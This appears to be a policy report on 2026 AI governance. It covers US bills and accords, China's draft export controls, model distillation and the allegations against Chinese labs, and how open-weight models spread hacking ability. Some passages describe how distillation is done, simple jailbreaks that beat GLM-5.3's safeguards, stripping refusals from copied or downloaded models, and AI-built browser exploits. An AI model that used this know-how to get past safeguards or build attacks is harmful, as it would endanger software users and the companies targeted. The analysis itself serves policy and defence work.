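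*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump and six firms signed a separate, voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names the firms as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Auditors might still find weak safeguards earlier than an investor's researchers did in June.

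### Who could block what under the bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Who could block what |
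|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | independent organisations | the government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | independent organisations | the government could stop any advanced model by withholding approval, which a developer would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | government evaluators working inside the companies | the Commerce Secretary could block the release of an unacceptably dangerous model and issue emergency orders to halt |

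An understaffed regulator would hold up harmless products under MONITOR, which keeps a model off the market until someone approves it. Under FRONTIER, developers apparently would not need approval, so the same regulator might let a dangerous model through. Hashim and colleagues regard MONITOR as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Companies would gain a legal process but lose the option of refusing to take part.

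The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which matters when customers cannot query the most powerful models. Officials could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, and developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months. Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling Fable 5 in about two months, so several generations of models might appear before the evaluators start work.

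A statute could also make officials say what danger they are trying to prevent. The July text of FRONTIER, since revised, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). If Anthropic's description of the Amazon finding was correct, the finding fell far below that threshold. If Sacks's description was correct, officials might have been able to argue that it qualified. Under such a statute, a judge or a member of Congress could have checked the officials' argument against the definition, which nobody could do with the June letter.

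None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, unlike a Senate draft from September, which combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills concern whether a model may be released or used at all, whereas the June order sorted people by nationality.

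### China's draft controls

China's government took a narrower view of what counts as an export when it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to install a restricted model on servers in Singapore, but a customer there could query the same model on servers in China without one. Under the American order, the customer would have needed a licensed provider in both cases.

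The Chinese draft resembles the older American position that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. It would help China keep the weights of restricted models at home while still letting its companies earn money from foreign customers and its officials supervise the providers. It would do little to stop foreigners from misusing a model by querying it, or from collecting its answers to train a copy. China's commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, but the draft leaves the company to decide whether to serve each user.

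### Public authority and arbitrary power

The argument for giving governments some authority starts with who is harmed when a company misjudges the danger. A developer that releases a model too early earns the revenue, while hospitals, banks and other outsiders suffer most of the attacks. The developer's managers answer to investors, and they know less than intelligence agencies do about which hostile groups are active and what those groups still lack. It would be odd to let a private company decide alone whether the public should bear that risk.

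In its protest on 12 June, Anthropic accepted in principle that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay proposing such a power, with protections against political favouritism.

Governments could also restrict a dangerous capability across the whole market, which no company can do alone. If one developer withholds the capability and its competitors sell it, that developer loses customers and attackers can still get it elsewhere. A rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage. The June order instead created one, because it took a single company's models off the market and left comparable tools available. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that without a common standard each company has to negotiate with the government by itself, and that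 a company already labelled a supply-chain risk has little power to refuse the government's demands.

That weakness makes an unwritten power dangerous. A government that can switch off a company's main product for undisclosed reasons can use the threat to win concessions unrelated to security, such as cheaper contracts or silence on a political question. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, when investors would worry about a sudden shutdown. Officials who help choose trusted partners can also reward friendly companies with early access to the best models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the "least answerable" instrument the administration had.

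A serious jailbreak could spread in hours, while a new regulation takes months, so some emergency power seems necessary. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the government withheld its criteria after the emergency had passed. A law could let officials halt a model at once but require them to give reasons within days. The order would then lapse unless an independent body or a court upheld it. The European Union already has a version of the slower part of this system. Published law lets its AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, although the office cannot make an American company serve European customers.

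### Defenders, allies and dependence

The order cut off many people the government wanted to protect. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software lost access to it for two weeks. Anthropic's foreign employees did too, and some of them might otherwise have been repairing the safeguards that had alarmed the government.

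Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. If 100 million foreigners use a model and one in a million is malicious, a ban removes 100 malicious users and 99,999,900 others, while malicious Americans keep full access. It may not remove all 100, because a foreign attacker using an American company's stolen API key looks like that company. State agencies, the declared target of the military intelligence rule, are the users best able to obtain such keys. A ban on foreigners is mostly an inconvenience for them, but honest foreign customers have no way around it.

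Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced that they would help design a national frontier model, according to RUSI. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls.

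Few countries can quickly build a frontier model of their own, given the resources required. Foreign customers already depended on private American companies, which had excluded foreigners before the government did. State control gave these customers a second American decision-maker to worry about, one with its own diplomatic and military interests. A foreign hospital or bank can reduce the risk of losing access by keeping a less capable model in reserve, preferably one whose weights it has already downloaded.

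## Can an outsider copy a model by querying it?

An outsider can copy some of a model's abilities by querying it, but not the model itself, because the provider sends out only answers and keeps the weights. Anyone who collects enough of those answers can train another model to produce similar ones, a method called distillation. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch, but it still requires a capable model to start from, chips to train it on and people who know how to do it.

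### How distillation works

Three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, introduced distillation in a 2015 paper. According to Quanta Magazine, they wanted to replace a cumbersome group of models with a single one. In their method, a "student" model learns to match the probability that a "teacher" model gives each possible answer, so it also learns which wrong answers were nearly right. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, because its API doesn't reveal these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in the Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now use "distillation" to mean training on text written by a stronger model.

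An outsider would typically work like this:

1. Choose the tasks. A developer whose model is bad at fixing software writes thousands of repair problems, or asks the teacher to invent them.
2. Collect the teacher's work. This can be finished answers, step-by-step reasoning or grades. To collect grades, the developer has the student answer a question and asks the teacher to score the answer against a list of criteria.
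3. Throw out the bad material, for example by running the code and keeping only what works.
4. Train the student to predict the teacher's answers token by token. If the teacher supplied grades, the training instead makes high-scoring answers more likely.
5. Let the student practise. In reinforcement learning, it attempts each problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. The student has to generate these attempts itself, which takes a lot of computing.

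AI companies routinely and lawfully distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A distilled model can even outperform the model it was trained to imitate. Lambert believes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus mainly because the company had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

Someone who steals a model's weights has an exact copy and needs only hardware to run it, while a distiller has text generated by the model and still has to train another model on it. But a distiller who loses access halfway through keeps a usable set of examples, whereas half a file of weights is nearly useless.

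### What carries over

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published a well-documented example using its own reasoning model, R1. It trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on two mathematics tests, MATH and the harder AIME, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

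| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only about 70% on the other two tests, so MATH alone makes it look like a much better copy than it is. Epoch AI warns that distilled models often do worse at recalling facts, and that their developers may have tuned them to particular tests. DeepSeek could also train on R1's full reasoning, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

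Distillation can also make the student worse. Lambert writes that researchers have seen this happen unexpectedly in many cases, so a copier has to experiment to find out which of the teacher's answers help.

### The allegations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use in China.

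| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of software tools | request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agent reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision | metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | metadata that led to specific researchers |

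Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced the kind of step-by-step examples that reasoning models train on.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same actors. It also competes with the three firms and used the allegations to argue for chip export controls it already supported. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

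OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China that month. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, and had evaded OpenAI's restrictions by using third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Google reported a case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

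Later accusations involved larger numbers. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba operation.

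### Resellers and shared accounts

The three companies reached Claude through resellers. Anthropic says these resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts, which it calls "hydra clusters". When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller opens another. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The evidence of copying is the pattern across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

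A copier can also buy transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. ClawBeat reports that resellers see their customers' conversations and that some sell the transcripts. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as much harder to stop than direct querying. The requests come from people doing real work, so their content doesn't show the provider that anyone is copying the model. Those people may not know that an AI developer has bought their conversations.

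### What the answers might cost

Anthropic did not disclose how long the exchanges were or what the copiers paid. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the price was $10 per million tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have contained 26 billion tokens and cost $260,000. That is about 0.2% of the $141 million the company spent on research compute in the year to September 2025.

Lambert assumes much longer exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for agents that read large amounts of code. At the same price, MiniMax would have paid $1.3 million to $3.3 million, or 0.9% to 2.3% of its research compute bill. At $50 per million tokens, the upper figure would rise to $16 million. This would be a serious expense, but stolen keys, resellers' discounts and shared subscriptions would reduce it.

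Training on the answers is cheap too. One pass over 26 billion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which costs about $40,000 at the prices used earlier for a training run. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens costs about $23 million. An outsider who starts with a downloaded open-weight model avoids the cost of training from scratch, but depends on someone else having published a good one.

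### Do queries explain the followers' progress?

American officials think an outsider can copy a model by querying it. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese firms and described distillation as the core of the firms' AI strategy. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

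Distilled examples can be useful even in small quantities because they show a strong model doing exactly the work the copier wants to learn. The 26 billion tokens in the estimate are under 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training set, but most of that set is ordinary text. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve their models meaningfully. The corresponding training set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion.

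DeepSeek is the most famous case of a follower catching up cheaply, but it fits the officials' account less well. Lambert considers its 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible. The agencies allege much more copying, from several companies, but the models they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, include Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but copying for those updates would not explain R1's original success.

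The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 was also about timing. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5. A Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes this reply, along with several experts who saw no evidence for the accusation.

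The reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have trained a nearly finished model on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 had also been available for three days in June, and 1,000 chips could train a 100-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens in less than a day. The dates allow for this late addition but are not evidence that Moonshot made it.

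Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes the strongest technical case against the officials' view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren argues that distilled examples mostly help a model get started, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Suppose a model succeeds on one attempt in 10,000. In 1,000 attempts, it has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, so the training has almost nothing to reward. If the teacher's examples raise its success rate to 5%, the same 1,000 attempts produce about 50 successes, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further.

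On these numbers the examples are very valuable, but a developer can get started in other ways. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without them, and it worked, though less efficiently. Companies can also pay experts to write out solutions, as American developers do. Beren suspects that Chinese companies prefer distillation because it is cheaper and easier than managing people, and says that Zyphra distils for the same reason. If so, cutting them off would raise their costs without stopping them. They would still need well-designed practice problems and reliable ways to score the results, because a teacher model's answers don't provide either.

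Epoch AI estimates that distillation could let a company match a model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It describes the evidence as patchy. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The cost of matching an existing model already falls about fourfold a year, so if distillation cuts the cost by a factor of four, it saves about as much as waiting a year.

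The evidence from company accounts is inconclusive. Of the two Chinese companies that have published accounts, only MiniMax splits its research compute the way a company saving on experiments would. MiniMax was also the heaviest user of Claude among the three firms accused in February. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

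The officials claim more than the evidence supports. Distillation probably helped some companies catch up months sooner in particular skills, especially coding by agents, but there is no public evidence that it was the main cause of any company's overall progress. A copy is also not necessarily worse than the original in every respect. The White House claimed in an April memo that copies fall short of the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true and gave GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills as an example.

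### Defences and honest users

Providers look for repetitive prompts, requests for detailed reasoning and groups of accounts that act together. But a hospital summarising a million records, or a researcher running a standard test, also sends huge numbers of similar prompts.

Anthropic has tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that resellers exploited most. But students and new companies are among the customers with the least paperwork to show.

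Hiding a model's reasoning keeps the most useful training material from anyone trying to copy the model. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, and Lambert thinks it probably did so because it feared distillation. Customers lost a way to see where an answer went wrong, and researchers whose work relied on the reasoning lost access to it. The protection is incomplete, as DeepSeek's prompts to Claude show.

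The American agencies recommend a more aggressive defence, subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's million customers are copying its model, and that its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The provider would spoil the answers of 900 copiers and about 5,000 honest customers, who would not know their answers had been altered. Anthropic dropped a similar plan for Fable 5 after protests in June. A serious copier might notice the changes anyway, since the agencies report that the Chinese firms test the quality of the answers they collect.

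A provider could also close its API and sell only finished products built on the model. That would make copying much harder but would cut off every business that builds its own software on the API. Lambert expects no leading company to do this soon.

Rules against copying restrict legitimate developers as well. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, written by an investor in the industry, points out that a Western company may legally train on the outputs of a Chinese open-weight model but not on those of GPT or Claude. Companies that obey the rules may therefore have a weaker model to learn from than those that ignore them.

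### Government action

The White House memo of 23 April promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and consider ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the bill would give officials 180 days to identify the companies and account networks responsible, require a public list of them, and allow but not require sanctions. Cloud companies worry about the cost of screening customers for links to the listed firms. Developers are still unsure how much they can tell one another about attacks without breaking antitrust law.

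The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a milder proposal from October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop advice for companies.

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and in September China threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain its AI models. Critics elsewhere question whether distillation is theft. Some experts in Shen's article note that a model's output is not copyrighted. American developers also trained on other people's work without permission, and Fortune (2026) contrasts Anthropic's complaint with the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright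 case. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but the safety concern is the same whoever owns the text.

### Why a copy may lack the original's safeguards

Some safeguards, such as the classifiers that protect Fable 5, are separate from the model, so a student model can't acquire them by imitating its answers. The student could learn the model's trained refusals if the copier included enough of them in the training data. But a copier who wants working code has a strong reason to delete refusals as failed answers, which leaves far more examples of helping than of refusing.

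A developer that copies a model can transfer restrictions to the copy if it wants them. DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. The developer who makes a copy therefore mostly determines whether it refuses to help with a weapon. Anthropic considers illicit copies "unlikely" to keep its protections, while the Jamestown Foundation, which studied dozens of Chinese papers on distillation, says only that they may not keep them.

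The teacher's safeguards still limit what a copier can collect. If a classifier blocks questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, the answers never reach the student's training data. This works less well for hacking, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. A student trained on thousands of harmless debugging sessions could become capable of hacking without any blocked answers in its training data. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, users can remove any safeguards it added.

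## How much do access controls achieve once similar models can be downloaded?

A provider's access controls keep a capability from attackers only until someone releases an equally capable model for download. In hacking, where the evidence is best, that took about four to seven months in 2026. The controls therefore give defenders time, which helps more where they can fix a weakness in weeks than where they need years.

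### Controls that disappear with publication

People who download a model need no account, so nobody can ban them. They can run it on machines its developer can't monitor, without the classifiers that check requests on a hosted service. The developer can't recall a version that turns out to be flawed. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its trained refusals, for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make.

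On 8 December 2026, Anthropic announced that it would stop every customer from using Claude to research ways to break encryption (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The same day, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had matched Anthropic's restricted model in hacking tests. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so it could not have imposed a ban like Anthropic's on people who already had the weights.

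Z.ai tried to prevent misuse of its GLM-5.3 model before publishing it in August. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, so a user who runs the model elsewhere is not subject to the screening and monitoring.

Safety training did not achieve much in GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers at AISI met even less resistance from K3.1 Pro. They reported that it refused none of the hacking tasks, even though they had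 not jailbroken or modified it.

Hosted models do not always resist misuse either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Both models predate Fable 5's stricter classifiers. Their providers could at least have closed the hacker's accounts, but nobody can cut off someone who is using a downloaded model.

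### Hardware and hosting companies

Few people own a machine that can run the largest open-weight models well. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would require 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $25,000 per chip, these would cost $450,000, excluding the rest of the server. But renting them at $2.25 per chip per hour would cost about $40 an hour, so a criminal who could never buy the hardware could still afford to rent it for a weekend.

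Smaller models weaken this limit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. The software developer jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night, and that it can carry out attacks with almost no human involvement. That is one developer's judgement, but it fits a longer trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. The finding concerns general performance, and small models may be further behind in long attacks.

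Most users of downloadable models run them on a hosting company's hardware. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That is about 9% of an estimated worldwide total of 5 billion tokens a second.

A hosting company has its customers' accounts and payment details and handles every request, so it could add classifiers and ban people much as OpenAI does. But when Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to develop attacks on the Firefox browser for *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, no provider refused, including Z.ai, the model's developer. The researchers described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers. If one host became stricter, customers could move to another or rent chips and run the model themselves.

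### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most detailed estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Of these tasks, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. AISI also ran each model ten times on a 32-step simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this attack.

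AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results. The table includes the December result for K3.1 Pro, which AISI tested on newer simulated networks.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
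| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | none; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | new networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

AISI's range of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. Its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the results from short tasks more than those from simulated networks because it has more short tasks. Also, when a model gets stuck partway through a long attack, testers can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

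Open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far through the attack.

In the December tests, K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences could be due to chance. Neither model could complete the hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models already had, so the best closed models had advanced beyond both. Martin reports that a successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results are only weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-defended companies.

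Open-weight models lag by a similar amount in general ability, but that gap did not narrow during the period when AISI saw them catching up in hacking. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind. It found that since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months on its index of many benchmarks.

Researchers disagree about whether open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier, a longer lag than Epoch AI's general figure. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in hacking. Its overall abilities resembled those of a model released in December 2025, while its hacking abilities resembled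 those of one released in February 2026.

Models may differ in hacking skill partly because developers choose which skills to train. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Kimi K3, by contrast, ranked third on one independent index of general ability, according to scaling01, but NIST reports that it failed in all 41 attempts to gain full control of a target program. The best closed models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. A weak score in one domain is therefore little guarantee that the developer's next model will also be weak there, and K3.1 Pro followed K3 within months.

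The date a capability spreads also depends on how it is measured. Fasano and colleagues treat the August release of GLM-5.3 as the point when models comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, became downloadable. Barry's index, counted back from that release, puts GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. AISI found no open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5 until K3.1 Pro. Hacking ability of roughly this kind therefore became downloadable between late August and November, about four to seven months after Anthropic first restricted it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of December 2026 in 2027.

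### What six months allows

Suppose a new hacking capability appears on day 0, vetted defenders get it on day 30, and an open-weight equivalent follows on day 180. Assume defenders take two weeks to check and report a flaw, the software's maintainers take two weeks to write a patch, and most users take 30 days to install it.

| Step | Flaw found on day 45 | Flaw found on day 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders report it | day 59 | day 154 |
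| Maintainers patch it | day 73 | day 168 |
| Most users have the patch | day 103 | day 198 |
| Compared with the open model's arrival | 77 days early | 18 days late |

The schedule depends on how quickly maintainers fix flaws. By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details private for up to 90 days while the maintainers work on it. If the maintainers need all 90 days to fix the flaw found on day 45, most users will have the patch on day 179, one day before attackers can download the model.

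Restricting access to a closed model stops attackers from buying a new capability on the day it is released, so they have to wait for open-weight developers to catch up. Those developers would need time to do so even if closed companies restricted nothing. The restriction helps only with abilities that open-weight models still lack. Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, so blocking it on a hosted model mostly sends attackers to other models.

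Defenders can get a new head start with each generation of models. If they always had a model six months ahead of the attackers', scanned all their software with it and installed every fix, attackers using a downloaded model would find few remaining flaws. In practice, many organisations install fixes late or never, so old flaws stay exploitable however good the newest defensive model is.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

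Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best documented attempt to use such a head start. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, about a month after the project began, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 400 of them in its own systems.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which volunteers maintain. Far fewer flaws reached each later stage of the work:

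| Serious flaws in open-source projects by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The count of reported flaws includes some that people had not yet assessed, because certain maintainers asked to receive them directly.

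Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most of the reports were still within the 90-day window, and it may have missed some that maintainers released without an announcement. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Assessing the flaws was also slow. If people took two months to assess the 1,752 flaws, they would need about five more months for the remaining 4,450, and an open-weight model could be released before they finished.

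Companies that control their own code fixed bugs much faster. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy. Many fixes therefore did not require access to the best model, which was restricted, though that access mattered more for flaws that weaker models miss.

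Some doubt that Glasswing achieved as much as Anthropic suggests. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that almost none of the flaws found had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic had already explained that it withheld details because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers.

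After five months, Anthropic claimed 421 fixes in its public ledger. The security company VulnCheck checked the ledger and could not reconcile its numbers, as one list had 70 standard vulnerability identifiers and another had 82. Maintainers can repair a flaw without requesting an identifier, so the fixes may still be real, but the mismatch means outsiders can't confirm the most important figure. VulnCheck still considers AI tools very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

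### When a fix helps the attacker

Open-source maintainers publish the code of a fix before most users receive it. During this interval, which security engineers call the patch gap, an attacker can read the change, work out which flaw it repairs and exploit that flaw. Doing so used to take considerable time and expertise.

Ament and colleagues tested whether an open-weight model could build working attacks on Firefox. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer.

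The low price does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success. Attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

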